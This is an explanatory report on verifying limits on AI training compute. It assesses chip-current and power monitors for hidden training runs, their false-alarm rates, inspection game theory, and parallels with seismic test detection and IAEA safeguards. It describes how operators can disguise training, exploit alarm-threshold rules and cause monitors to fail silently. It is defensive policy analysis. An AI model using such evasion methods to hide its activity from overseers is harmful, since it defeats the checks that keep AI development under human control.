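Pooling can delay detection. The simulated violators trained from the first window of the day, but a real one might start after months of honest work. The product typically shrinks by about 18% with each honest window, so after a long quiet period it would take many suspicious windows to raise it again. A verifier should therefore restart the test regularly, such as daily. Even then, some disguised runs took many hours to detect, and a cluster of 100,000 H100s can pass 10^24 FLOP in seven hours.

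The guarantee also assumes that a false alarm in one window doesn't make another more likely. But a real site might run the same rhythmic, permitted program for weeks. A few sites might then have a false alarm every day while most never have one. For this reason, Kimpson and colleagues recommend calibrating the test on each facility's records.

### A monitor fitted only to declared work

Kimpson's November 2026 method, which he calls a signature check, compares a chip's electrical current with recordings of declared work. The tests used 23.4 hours of recordings from one NVIDIA H200 running a small language model with 168 million parameters. The declared work consisted of reading users' prompts, generating tokens and sitting idle.

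Kimpson built and tested the monitor in four steps.

1. He cut recordings of the declared work into five-second windows and described each by 25 features of its current, such as how its variation is spread across frequencies.
2. He fitted an isolation forest to these windows alone. This method splits the data at random until each window stands by itself. An unusual window separates after few splits and gets a high score.
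3. He set the alarm threshold at the 95th percentile of the scores in separate recordings of declared work, which was 0.629.
4. He ran the monitor on a day of recordings that he had used for neither purpose. An alarm started when three of five consecutive windows passed the threshold, and ended after five in a row stayed below it.

A new five-second window starts every second, so successive windows overlap and are not independent. If they were independent, the three-of-five rule would turn a 5% chance of flagging one window into a 0.12% chance of an alarm, but the overlap makes the real reduction smaller.

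The test day included 192 episodes of training hidden within token generation, lasting from 5.1 seconds to four minutes. The recording cut four of them short, and the monitor caught the other 188, with a median delay of three seconds. An alarm was already on when 47 of them began. The monitor still caught all 188 when Kimpson set the threshold anywhere from the 90th to the 99th percentile, or varied the rule from two of three windows to five of five. In separate tests on development recordings, it flagged at least 99.9% of training windows under each of five disguises.

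There was also only one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. That sounds excellent for one chip, but at the same rate 100,000 separately monitored chips would produce

100,000 ÷ 8.8 ≈ 11,400 alarms per hour

The true rate could be much lower or much higher, because the chip was idle for most of those 8.8 hours.

| Declared work on the test day | Hours | False alarms | 95% upper bound per hour |
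|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 8.35 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Generating tokens | 0.475 | 0 | 6.3 |
| Reading prompts | 0 | Not tested | None |

For 100,000 chips generating tokens, the upper bound is 630,000 false alarms an hour. The bounds are approximate because they assume that false alarms occur independently.

A verifier would have to pool alarms across chips, which Kimpson did not test. A large training run uses many chips at the same time, while chance alarms should be scattered. If 0.1% of chips were in alarm at any moment, the top of Kimpson's range for idle chips, a site with 100,000 chips would have about 100 in alarm. If those alarms were independent, the number would rarely differ from 100 by more than 20 or 30. The verifier could ignore anything below 200 and still notice a hidden run on 1,000 chips immediately. A run on fewer than about 100 chips might stay below that limit, but it would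 need more than nine months to reach 10^24 FLOP. Pooling would be unreliable if something affected many chips together. A software update, for example, might change the current of every chip on the site and set off thousands of alarms.

The detection results also depend on a narrow margin. The lowest score of any window in the hardest hidden run was 0.658. When Kimpson repeatedly resampled the recordings used to set the threshold, the threshold varied between 0.545 and 0.641. A slightly noisier day of declared work could have raised it above the scores of some hidden training, which would then have gone undetected.

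### Loud and silent failure

The signature check uses two sets of recordings, one to fit the forest and one to set the threshold. Kimpson removed some of the declared work from them to see what happens when a verifier's recordings are incomplete.

| Work used to fit the forest | Work used to set the threshold | Result on the test day | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three kinds | Token generation and idle | Caught all 188 hidden episodes, with one false alarm | None |
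| Token generation only | Token generation only | In alarm for 99.97% of idle time | Loud |
| Token generation only | Token generation and idle | Missed all 188 hidden episodes, with no false alarms | Silent |

A loud failure raises alarms on declared work. This wastes time, but the verifier can see that something is wrong with the recordings, and someone will fix it. In a silent failure, the monitor misses hidden training and raises no alarms on declared work. The forest in the last row failed this way. Its training data included no idle chips, so it gave idle windows high scores. Those scores pushed the 95th-percentile threshold up to 0.786, and hidden training scored below that.

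The broken monitor raised no alarms, and therefore no false ones, so anyone comparing the two monitors by their alarm logs would have chosen it over the working one. A lack of alarms is therefore no evidence that an operator is honest, or even that the monitor works.

The remedy is the deliberate test training described earlier, known as a positive control. The working monitor flagged 100% of the windows in such a test and the silent one flagged 0.17%, so a single test would have exposed this failure. Establishing a detection rate takes more tests. If a monitor catches 59 controls out of 59, the verifier can be 95% confident that it catches at least 95% of training of that kind, because 0.95^59 is about 0.05.

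Hidden training in either set of recordings can also make the alarm fail silently. In some of Kimpson's tests of this, plain training still set off the alarm but hidden training no longer did. He concludes that controls must resemble the declared work as closely as the hidden work would.

Reference recordings also go out of date. When Kimpson used only about four minutes of token generation from one day as the reference, the check flagged 29% of token generation from other days, compared with 11% of the rest of the same run. A verifier would have to record each kind of declared work over several days, and probably again whenever the operator changed its models or software.

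### How much later studies have filled the gap

In April 2026, Ansari found that no published study gave a false-positive rate for detecting training from power use. He thought regulators would need that rate before basing decisions on power monitoring. He also found that nobody had systematically tested workload classifiers against operators trying to evade them. Studies published between June and November have supplied figures for both, though under limited conditions.

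| Study | False alarms | Permitted work tested |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 3.06% of 30-second windows | Inference and non-AI programs on one to eight chips, using power and eight other counters |
| Kimpson and colleagues | 1% of five-minute windows by design; 3 in 2,000 days with pooling | Simulated inference at a data centre |
| Kimpson | 1 in 8.8 hours | One chip, mostly idle |

None of these rates comes from a data centre serving real customers, and they may not hold for a different set of permitted work. Gargiulo and Kulp published two versions of their current-probe classifier, one fitted only to ordinary work and one also fitted to disguised training. Kimpson ran both on his own recordings. The first flagged only 2.4% of the windows in which the chip was reading prompts, but missed one of three hidden runs completely. The second caught all three, but flagged every prompt-reading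 window as training. Kimpson's equipment differed from theirs, which may explain part of the result. Still, a regulator that chose the second version because it detected more disguised training would have wrongly flagged every chatbot service whose chips read prompts this way.

Demonstrating a false-alarm rate low enough for a large site would take far more data. To show with 95% confidence that 100,000 separately monitored chips produce no more than one false alarm a day, a verifier would need about 7.2 million chip-hours with no false alarms. The whole site could provide that in three days, but a single chip would take more than 800 years.

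### How the IAEA sets its targets

The IAEA starts from the violation it wants to detect. For each state, its planners set performance targets, such as the probability of detecting the diversion of one significant quantity of nuclear material within a given period, and then choose how often and how thoroughly to inspect. The probability need not be close to 100%; one example in the IAEA's glossary is a check of fresh fuel with a 50% chance of finding gross defects. An AI agreement could similarly require a 90% chance of detecting an undeclared run of 10^24 FLOP within a week, and leave technical staff to work out the thresholds.

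False alarms arise because measurements are imperfect. For each accounting period, the IAEA calculates the material unaccounted for:

opening inventory + additions − removals − closing inventory

In a nuclear facility that handles countable items, such as fuel assemblies, the difference between the recorded and physical inventory should be zero, and inspectors should investigate any other result. In a plant that handles powders or liquids, the difference is almost never exactly zero, so the IAEA tests whether measurement error could explain it. Verifying computing involves both problems, since inspectors can count chips exactly but can only estimate what the chips did.

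For a plant that separates plutonium from used fuel, the IAEA expects a standard error of about 1%. If the plant handles 800 kilograms between inventories, that is 8 kilograms, the same as a significant quantity. Assuming normally distributed errors, the choice of threshold would look like this:

| Alarm if more than this is missing | False-alarm rate | Chance of detecting a diversion of 8 kg |
|---|---|---|
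| 8.0 kg | 16% | 50% |
| 13.2 kg | 5% | 26% |
| 18.6 kg | 1% | 9% |

None of these settings is satisfactory. To detect 95% of such diversions with a false-alarm rate of 5%, inspectors would have to cut the standard error to about 2.4 kilograms. The IAEA supplements accounting with seals and cameras. It can also add up the unaccounted-for material over several periods, which helps for the same reason as pooling a day of power readings. The total from a steady diversion grows in proportion to the number of periods, while random errors partly cancel out.

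### When the operator knows the threshold

Unlike random errors, operators can respond to the choice of threshold. The handbook chapter *Inspection games* treats inspection as a statistical test in which the inspected party can manipulate the data. *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) examines the case where the inspector announces the test in advance and the operator then decides whether to cheat.

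In the simplest version, the operator gains *d* from cheating undetected, loses *b* if caught and loses *f* if falsely accused. An operator that complies and isn't accused gains and loses nothing. The false-alarm rate is α. The miss rate, β, is the lowest the inspector can guarantee at that false-alarm rate when the operator cheats in the way that is hardest to detect. The best false-alarm rate is the one that solves

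*d* × β − *b* × (1 − β) = −*f* × α

The left side is what the operator can expect from cheating, and the right side is what it can expect from complying. The false alarm rate set here is the lowest at which the operator does no better by cheating than by complying. At a higher rate, the inspector would disturb honest operators more often without deterring any more cheating.

An agreement with a larger penalty for cheating has to tolerate fewer false alarms. In the plutonium plant example, suppose the operator could divert 8 kilograms, and a false accusation would harm it half as much as a successful diversion would benefit it. If the penalty is four times the gain from diversion, the inspector can deter diversion by catching only 20% of attempts, with a false-alarm rate of about 3.4%. If the penalty only equals the gain, the inspector has to catch about 55%, and the false-alarm rate rises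 to 19%.

False accusations also weaken deterrence directly. They make compliance less attractive, because an operator that expects accusations anyway has less to lose by cheating.

Since β applies to an operator using its best disguise, the relevant detection rate for the chip counters is 43%, not 98.9%. If 43% were also the chance of catching a whole violation, and false accusations did no harm, cheating would no longer be worthwhile once the penalty exceeded about 1.3 times the gain (0.57 ÷ 0.43). A law could easily impose such a penalty on a company trying to save money. But a state that expected a lasting military advantage from AI might not be deterred by any penalty other states could impose, whatever the alarm threshold. The monitor could then only provide a warning.

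An operator can also exploit the rule that sets the threshold. *Cerium ruthenium low-energy antineutrino measurements for safeguarding military naval reactors* (2021) finds that when inspectors must keep false alarms below 5%, the inspected party can choose conditions that force them to raise the threshold. It proposes designing the test for the permitted conditions that are least favorable to the inspector. The signature check has a similar weakness, because the most variable declared work sets the threshold for everything else. In Kimpson's data, the idle chip was the most variable. An agreement could limit how variable declared work may be, or set a separate threshold for each kind of work.

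Avenhaus and Okada also considered continuous monitoring, in which the inspector wants to detect a violation early and the operator wants to delay detection. Under their assumptions, two numbers are enough to compare tests: the average time to an alarm when the operator complies, which should be long, and the average time when it cheats, which should be short. For the day-long test of the building meter, the average is about 1,000 days when the operator complies. When it cheats, the average is several hours for most disguised runs, but the test would never catch some runs that use the hardest disguise.

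If deterrence works as the theory predicts, the operator complies and every alarm is false. Governments would have to keep paying for a monitor that had never caught anyone, and keep answering its alarms. They could not tell from the alarms alone whether the monitor was deterring violations or missing them, so they would need positive controls for as long as the agreement lasted.

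## How do these methods compare with seismic monitoring and instruments in nuclear plants?

Governments already operate two monitoring systems that need few inspectors, and designers of compute monitoring borrow ideas from both. A worldwide network of seismic stations detects underground nuclear tests from hundreds or thousands of kilometres away. It works without the tester's cooperation, but analysts have to distinguish explosions from earthquakes. The IAEA leaves cameras, seals and radiation detectors in place inside nuclear plants. Little about an enrichment plant's product can be detected from outside, so the instruments have to be inside, where they depend on the owner's permission.

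### How an explosion differs from an earthquake

An underground explosion pushes rock outward in every direction. This mainly produces P-waves, which move rock back and forth along their path. In an earthquake, two masses of rock slide past each other. This produces much stronger S-waves, which shake rock from side to side, and stronger surface waves, which travel along the ground, than an explosion does. The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) describes three ways to tell explosions from earthquakes.

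- **Depth.** An event that definitely began more than about 10 kilometres down is unlikely to be an explosion.
- **Body waves against surface waves.** Seismologists calculate one magnitude from the P-waves, which pass through the body of the Earth, and another from the surface waves. If an explosion and a shallow earthquake have the same body-wave magnitude, the earthquake has the larger surface-wave magnitude.
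- **P-waves against S-waves.** The surface waves of a small event disappear in background noise. Stations within about 1,600 kilometres can instead compare its high-frequency P-waves and S-waves. In some regions this identifies explosions of only a few tons.

A nuclear explosion and an earthquake can be almost the same size, so seismic monitoring has to use other features of their signals to tell them apart. The National Academies show how much the signals differ by comparing a magnitude 5.6 nuclear explosion with a magnitude 5.7 earthquake, both at the Nevada Test Site and both recorded by a station in Pasadena, California.

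Seismologists need reliable tests because innocent events are common. About 21 events a day exceed magnitude 4 worldwide, and the number rises tenfold for each unit drop in magnitude. Mining companies also set off several million tons of explosives a year. Even so, the National Research Council puts the number of "problem events" at fewer than about one a year, few enough for inspectors to visit. By comparison, 100 data centres would produce about 36 false alarms a year at the simulated false-alarm rate for a day's pooled power readings.

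Seismic waves can't show whether an explosion was nuclear or chemical. Confirming that it was nuclear takes radioactive debris, a visit to the site, or radioactive xenon gas, which can seep out through cracks in the rock for weeks. A power meter likewise can't confirm that a computing job with a rhythmic power draw is training.

### The monitoring network and its limit

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits all nuclear explosions. It is not in force, because nine of the 44 states that must ratify it have yet to do so. But the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) in Vienna already runs the treaty's International Monitoring System.

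The design calls for 50 primary seismic stations, which send data continuously, and 120 auxiliary ones, whose data the CTBTO requests after the primary stations detect something. Another 11 stations detect sound in the oceans, 60 detect very low-pitched sound in the air, and 80 collect radioactive particles. Half of these 80 also collect xenon. By February 2026, the CTBTO had certified 307 of the 337 planned facilities, which include laboratories as well as stations (CTBTO, 2026).

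Planners expected the finished network to detect an explosion of one kiloton, equal to 1,000 tons of TNT, anywhere in the world if the tester made no attempt to hide it. The network surpassed this before it was complete. With 38 primary stations sending data in late 2007, it had a 90% chance of detecting and locating explosions of these sizes:

| Region | Where rock carries waves well | Where rock absorbs them |
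|---|---|---|
| Whole world | 0.22 kilotons | 0.56 kilotons |
| Asia, Europe and North Africa | 0.09 kilotons | 0.22 kilotons |

The CTBTO's 2026 figure for identifying an event as consistent with a nuclear test is about 500 tonnes, or half a kiloton. Identifying an event this way can take a clearer signal than detecting it. National systems can be more sensitive near places of particular interest. In 2012 the National Research Council gave a limit of about 20 tons for American monitoring within 1,600 kilometres.

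The treaty's stations stand on the territory of the states they monitor, so other states need a reason to trust the data. The CTBTO encrypts and authenticates readings, fits stations with devices that detect intruders, and sends the data over a dedicated communications system. Any member state can keep its own copy. If a host switched off its own station, waves from a nuclear test would still reach stations abroad, whereas an operator that disables a data centre's only meter leaves the verifier with no reading.

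### The 150-kiloton dispute

The earlier Threshold Test Ban, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1974 and observed from 1976, limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, so verifying it required measuring explosions as well as detecting them. Politics influenced the choice of limit more than seismology did. According to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), President Nixon proposed 100 kilotons in Moscow, and Henry Kissinger raised the figure overnight because the American defence secretary insisted on at least 150.

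To check the limit, seismologists converted an explosion's magnitude into its yield, the energy it released:

magnitude = *A* + *B* × log₁₀(yield in kilotons)

They find *A* and *B* from explosions of known yield. For most tests above one kiloton, *B* is about 0.75. *A* depends on where the explosion took place, because hot rock deep under Nevada absorbs P-waves, while the older, cooler rock under the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan lets them through. The National Research Council gives *A* as 4.05 for Nevada and 4.45 for Kazakhstan. A Soviet test exactly at the limit would therefore have had a magnitude of

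4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀(150) ≈ 6.08

An analyst who used Nevada's value of *A* would have calculated a yield of

10^((6.08 − 4.05) ÷ 0.75) ≈ 510 kilotons

The United States had seen this error in one of its own tests. In 1965 it set off an 80-kiloton explosion in Alaska, and the Nevada formula put the yield at 300 kilotons.

American officials accepted in 1977 that Soviet magnitudes needed correcting, but they chose too small a correction. *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests* (Evernden and Marsh, 1987) puts the official correction at 0.2 magnitude units and the measured one at 0.45. Two independent lines of evidence supported the larger number. Surface waves, which are hardly affected by the deep rock that weakens P-waves, gave much lower yields for the same Soviet tests. The travel times of P-waves pointed to the same correction. With a correction of 0.2, a legal 150-kiloton test would still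 have looked like about 280 kilotons by the formula above.

The official correction was deliberately cautious, to avoid underestimating Soviet tests, and it led to a series of false alarms. From 1981 to 1990 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations, and the Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984) treated the violations as established. Even with their larger correction, Evernden and Marsh estimated a few Soviet tests at 155 to 195 kilotons. They thought small errors in the method could explain this, and van der Vink and Paine found every test within the scatter expected from legal explosions.

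The Reagan administration wanted to replace seismic measurements with an on-site method called CORRTEX. Technicians lower a cable into a hole about 10 metres from the bomb, and the explosion's shock wave crushes the cable from the end. The speed at which it shortens indicates the yield. Because the cable is so close to the bomb, small errors in the measured distance matter. For a bomb 700 metres down with a yield near 150 kilotons, an error of one metre changes the yield estimate by about 50 kilotons.

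In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union each measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. At the Nevada test, CORRTEX reportedly measured 155 to 163 kilotons, which would have put the United States over the 150-kiloton limit. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that distant Soviet seismic stations had measured 140 kilotons, in line with the plan. American officials said the test was legal, and they were probably right, because CORRTEX was accurate only to within a factor of about 1.3. But measurement error could also have explained the high readings from Soviet tests that American officials had called likely violations.

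The experiment also provided a Soviet explosion of known yield that could be used to correct the formula. The US government refused to publish the yield, even though the Soviet Union had agreed to its release, so independent seismologists had to use yields from a Soviet journal. Measurements from Norway agreed with the published yields to within 30% for the four explosions they could check, which was as good as the accuracy claimed for CORRTEX. The Senate approved the treaty in 1990, with new on-site measurements included.

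Van der Vink and Paine conclude that opponents of a test ban exaggerated the uncertainty to delay one. Neither was neutral, since van der Vink had directed a congressional study that defended seismic methods, and Paine worked for an environmental group that had helped to set up stations near the Soviet test site. Still, the size of the geological error doesn't depend on whether they were right about the opponents' motives.

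### From magnitudes to watts

A verifier who converts a chip's power into a rate of computation faces the same kind of equation. After subtracting overhead from the measured power,

log(power) = log(energy per operation) + log(operations per second)

When a verifier estimates training compute from energy use, energy per operation plays the role that the constant *A* plays in estimating a nuclear test's yield from its seismic magnitude. A verifier who gets it wrong will make the same kind of mistake as the analysts who applied Nevada's formula to tests in Kazakhstan, where the wrong value of *A* threw off yield estimates by a factor of about 3.4. On an A100, energy per operation varied 25-fold across number formats and data, and still varied twofold when the format was known.

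To calibrate seismic estimates, the treaty's original protocol called for each side to give the other the yields of two past tests in each geologically distinct area. This works because the rock under a test site stays the same for decades. A verifier could likewise calibrate measurements of an operator's chips by running a known workload on them, but the calibration would hold only for similar workloads at the same clock speed, and the operator could change the workload and clock speed within minutes.

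Measurement uncertainty also helps a cheater more in computing than in nuclear testing. In 1974, American seismic estimates were accurate to within a factor of two, so 95% of measurements of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. A 300-kiloton explosion had only about a 1 in 40 chance of measuring 150 or less, and was just as likely to measure more than 600, although some officials described the uncertainty as room to test at 300. Unlike a weapons tester, an operator can choose which way the error goes, by picking hidden work that uses little energy. This is why a twofold uncertainty leaves so much room for hidden computation on an A100.

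Combining measurements helps only if their errors are independent. Van der Vink and Paine give the formula for *Z* methods that are each accurate to within a factor *K*:

combined factor = *K*^(1 ÷ √*Z*)

If their random errors are independent, combining two methods that are each accurate to within a factor of two reduces the uncertainty to a factor of 1.6, and combining three reduces it to 1.5. Seismic estimates based on P-waves, surface waves and waves trapped in the Earth's crust meet this condition. Two power meters on the same chip don't, because low-energy work would skew both estimates in the same direction.

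The Threshold Test Ban Treaty allowed one or two slight, unintended breaches a year because designers can't predict a bomb's yield exactly. A compute agreement could include a similar allowance for training runs that finish slightly over their declared size.

### North Korea and Lop Nor

The seismic network detected all six nuclear tests that North Korea has declared, according to the CTBTO. The National Research Council reports that seismologists readily detected, located and identified the first two, in 2006 and 2009, and that stations outside the official network later refined the locations. The verifiers needed no access to North Korea, so the network can detect tests by a state that doesn't cooperate. But North Korea announced its tests, so they aren't evidence that the network can catch a state that is trying to hide one.

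A dispute over an event in China illustrates the harder case. On 6 February 2026, Thomas DiNanno, a senior US State Department official, accused China of a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. Eleven days later, his colleague Christopher Yeaw said a station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event about 720 kilometres away, at China's Lop Nor test site. Deccan Chronicle's *US Reveals New Details of Alleged Chinese Nuclear Test* quotes Yeaw as saying that the event fitted neither an earthquake nor a mining blast. China called the accusation "completely groundless" and a pretext to resume US testing.

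On the day of the accusation, the CTBTO said its network had detected no event consistent with a nuclear test at that time. After Yeaw spoke, it said it had recorded "two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart". The statements are compatible because the events were far below the 500-tonne level, and the CTBTO said it couldn't determine their cause with confidence from those data alone.

NORSAR, a Norwegian foundation that monitors nuclear tests, found the signal independently. The signal's P-waves were strong compared with its S-waves, as they are in an explosion. But some earthquakes produce the same pattern, and only one good station had recorded the event. NORSAR concluded that it could neither confirm nor refute the allegation (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*).

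The formula gives a rough idea of the size. For very small explosions the National Research Council sets *B* to 1, which gives

10^(2.75 − 4.45) ≈ 0.02 kilotons, or 20 tons

That agrees with the estimate of "perhaps tens of tons" from a NORSAR seismologist in NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026). Yeaw said that China had muffled the explosion by setting it off in a large underground chamber, a method called decoupling. Liang cites estimates that this reduces the apparent yield of a test in hard rock by a factor of 20 to 40, compared with a record of 70 in salt. Since Lop Nor's rock is hard, the signal could have come from a natural tremor, an unmuffled 20-ton explosion or a muffled one of 400 to 800 tons.

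Other evidence hasn't settled the question. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* found nothing conclusive in pictures of the site. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, re-examined three days of the network's data by comparing them with recordings of earlier events in the region. This search found 30 events in the region during those days, while the official bulletin listed one. Most occurred during working hours, which suggests mining and other industry. Analysts still need to check these candidates, and Kitov doesn't identify any as a nuclear test.

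This search resembles Kimpson's signature check, but seismic recordings remain useful for much longer. Kitov used recordings of earthquakes and blasts spanning more than 20 years, whereas Kimpson's check began to flag ordinary work when its reference came from a single day.

On 30 September 2026, American researchers set off chemical explosives underground to improve detection of muffled nuclear tests. *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes the experiment as an effort to better detect low-yield tests. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) links it to the kind of test China is alleged to have conducted. Developers of compute monitors could run similar experiments by disguising the training of small models and publishing their monitors' readings.

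Every monitoring system has a limit below which it can't reliably detect violations. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988) argued that a ban can still be worthwhile if its benefits outweigh what a violator could gain below that limit. For nuclear tests, experts can estimate that gain. Liang reports that explosions under 100 tons could help with safety tests and simple low-yield weapons, while those between 100 tons and a kiloton could help improve more advanced designs. Nobody has a comparable list of what a violator could gain from training runs too small to detect reliably.

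### Instruments inside nuclear plants

The IAEA uses instruments at declared nuclear plants to check that nobody diverts material or uses the site for something undeclared, so the instruments don't have to find the site. Wagman and Nicula-Golovei's *The Evolution of Safeguards Technology* reports an IAEA count of more than 1,300 surveillance cameras at nuclear facilities in 2021. The cameras run day and night to maintain "continuity of knowledge", an unbroken record of what has happened to the material since inspectors last measured it. If the record has no gaps, inspectors don't have to measure everything again. Someone still has to review the pictures, and the IAEA is developing AI software to help.

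Seals do a similar job more cheaply. A seal on a container shows inspectors whether someone has opened it, though it doesn't keep anyone out. Inspectors also seal their own unattended instruments. A compute verifier could use seals on server racks, network cables and current probes.

Other instruments measure the process itself. Enrichment plants raise the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges. In 2015 the IAEA introduced a monitor that measures this share continuously. It counts gamma rays from the uranium-235 in a pipe and uses the gas's pressure and temperature to calculate the total amount of uranium there. Flow and load measurements can show how much material enters and leaves.

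The Rokkasho reprocessing plant in Japan needs far more equipment, because it can separate up to 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, a thousand times the IAEA's significant quantity. Engineers designed more than 20 monitoring systems for it, with hundreds of neutron and gamma detectors that send readings in real time to an IAEA centre at the plant. A data centre with monitors on its chips, network and power supply would have a similar monitoring setup.

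Instruments can also send readings straight to the IAEA's headquarters in Vienna. Nuclear Engineering International describes a trial at the Mochovce power plant in Slovakia in which cameras took a picture every five minutes. Once a day, a satellite link sent the pictures and the data from electronic seals to Vienna. Both were encrypted so that outsiders couldn't read them, and authenticated so that the IAEA could check that they came from its own instruments and hadn't been altered.

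Authentication matters most for joint-use equipment, which the operator and the inspectors share to save money and space. For example, a plant may already have a good flow meter, and adding a second might require new pipework. To share the meter, the inspectors need a way to test it themselves and their own copy of its signal, ideally taken before it reaches the operator's computers. A chip's counters would also be joint-use equipment, but the verifier can currently read them only through the operator's software. The gateway that Cankaya and colleagues propose is closer to nuclear practice because its glass splitters give each side its own copy of the traffic.

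Iran's case shows how much these instruments can reveal and how a host country can limit them. In April 2021, inspectors verified that Iran had begun enriching uranium from 5% to 60%, much closer to the 90% used in weapons, according to Georgia Tech. But a law passed by Iran's parliament had reduced cooperation with the IAEA. In December 2021, Iran agreed to let the IAEA replace damaged cameras at its Karaj site, but it would withhold the recordings from inspectors until other countries lifted their sanctions, Al-Monitor (2021) reports.

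Hosts also worry about spying. After Iranian claims that hackers could use the cameras, the IAEA's director, Rafael Grossi, showed one to journalists. The Jerusalem Post quotes him as saying a cyberattack was impossible because the camera had no connection to a general network. That protects the host, but someone must then collect the recordings. A remote link warns the verifier sooner but gives the host more reason to worry about spying.

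### Five differences

The table compares the two nuclear systems with a power meter on a data centre and with instruments at the chip, such as counters and current probes.

| Question | Seismic network | Instruments in nuclear plants | Power meter on a building | Instruments at the chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the signal leave the site unaided? | Yes, through rock for thousands of kilometres | Rarely in a useful form | Only along the power lines | Hardly at all |
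| Who owns the sensor? | Host states run the treaty's stations; other states have their own | The IAEA, or the operator for some shared equipment | The verifier or the electricity company | The operator for counters; the verifier for probes |
| What innocent activity looks similar? | Earthquakes and mining blasts | Maintenance, permitted movements and measurement error | Batches of inference and other rhythmic work | Scientific computing and some inference |
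| What fixes the signature? | Nature, though local rock and muffling alter its strength | Nature, for radiation from each isotope | Mostly software, including power smoothing | Physics in part, but largely software and chip design |
| Can it reveal undeclared sites? | Yes, if the explosion is large enough | No; this takes satellites, intelligence and other searches | No | No |

A building's power meter resembles a seismic station in that both record a combined signal from some distance, but in almost every other respect it resembles the instruments in a nuclear plant.

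### Detection from afar or meters inside?

Seismology is a hopeful precedent for compute monitoring. A training run on 100,000 chips has large physical effects, and the rhythm that Dominion recorded on its grid shows that a data centre's work can be detected from outside the building. Training also lasts for weeks, so a monitor gets many chances to detect it, whereas an explosion is over in a fraction of a second. Seismologists needed decades to reach their present accuracy. According to the National Research Council, nearby stations have improved sensitivity by as much as ten times in many continental areas, partly with data from networks built to study earthquakes. Utilities' existing recorders could similarly help monitor large data centres.

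The comparison with seismic monitoring is weaker when the violator tries to hide. Muffling a nuclear test requires a large underground chamber, and the National Research Council notes that it makes radioactive gas more likely to escape, because the explosion doesn't heat and seal the surrounding rock as it otherwise would. Meta's power smoothing, by contrast, cost little and had a legitimate purpose. The electricity grid also belongs to the host country or its companies, so a foreign verifier needs permission to monitor it, whereas a seismologist in Norway can study an explosion in Kazakhstan without permission.

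The rules also differ, because a comprehensive test ban prohibits every nuclear explosion, however small, while most compute agreements would leave data centres running and prohibit only some of their work. Enrichment plants pose the same problem, since the same kind of centrifuge can produce fuel for a reactor or material for a bomb. Harack and colleagues argue for cooperative verification because states can use satellites and intelligence to learn the broad outline of a rival's investment in chips and power, but need equipment inside the data centre to learn the details of its computations.

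A data centre is harder to meter than a nuclear plant. A plant operator cannot change the gamma rays that uranium-235 gives off, and any uranium that leaves the plant is missing from the inventory. Undeclared computation leaves no such gap, because the chips stay in place and the operator can copy the resulting model without removing the original.

In War on the Rocks, Daley separates three problems that a compute agreement would face: detecting a secret cluster, accounting for a run split among several sites, and coping with algorithmic progress, which gets more capability from the same computation. Seismic monitoring is a precedent for the first, but no known signal from a data centre travels as far as a seismic wave. The IAEA's accounting for nuclear material is a better precedent for the second. Neither helps much with the third, because 10^25 FLOP can train a much better model now than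 it could a few years ago, whereas a kiloton is as destructive as it was in 1974.

The nuclear plant is therefore the closer model for declared data centres, with the verifier's own instruments inside and seals to protect them. The seismic network is better protected against what happened at Karaj, because its readings leave the host's control as soon as the station sends them. A compute agreement could copy this feature without publishing an operator's secrets by having each sensor send signed hashes of its readings abroad at once while the full readings stayed in the data centre. The host could still refuse to hand over the readings, as Iran did, but it could not alter them later without the verifier finding out.

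## What should follow an alarm?

An alarm means a monitor's readings don't match the work an operator declared. The cause may be an error in the declaration, a fault in the monitor or a breach of the agreement, and the alarm doesn't show which. Kimpson found that inspectors can also cause an alarm by leaving some of the declared work out of their reference recordings.

Kimpson compares such alarms to the IAEA's anomalies, which are unusual conditions that might result from a diversion of nuclear material or that prevent inspectors from ruling one out. Refusing to let inspectors in can itself be an anomaly, and a compute agreement could treat missing records the same way.

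### How treaties turn suspicion into a visit

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the two governments discussed letting inspectors visit the sites of doubtful events. Daley recounts in War on the Rocks that Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, offered three visits a year and Washington asked for seven. They also disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty. The talks failed, and the treaty signed later that year left out underground tests, the kind that required intrusive inspection. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government should accept, and Daley points out that neither came from a seismologist.

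A quota protects the host from endless visits, but it can leave most alarms unexplained. Suppose a year brings *N* false alarms and one real violation, all equally suspicious, and inspectors may make *Q* visits. The chance that they visit the real violation is

*Q* ÷ (*N* + 1)

The earlier estimate for 100 data centres was 36 false alarms a year. If there is one real violation among them, three visits have an 8% chance of including it and seven have a 19% chance. If inspectors could first explain 30 of the false alarms by asking questions and checking records, seven cases would remain, including the violation. Three visits would then have a 43% chance of including it, and seven would cover every case. The number of visits an agreement needs therefore depends on how many false alarms inspectors can explain without a visit.

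The *Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1996) subjects inspections to a vote instead of an annual quota. A state that suspects another should, where possible, ask it for an explanation first, and the other state must answer within 48 hours. The suspecting state can also request an inspection straight away, based on data from the treaty's monitoring network, its own technical intelligence or both. *Article IV*, an analysis on the Federation of American Scientists' website, reports that some negotiators opposed using national intelligence this way because they feared that the states with the best satellites and sensors would use it selectively.

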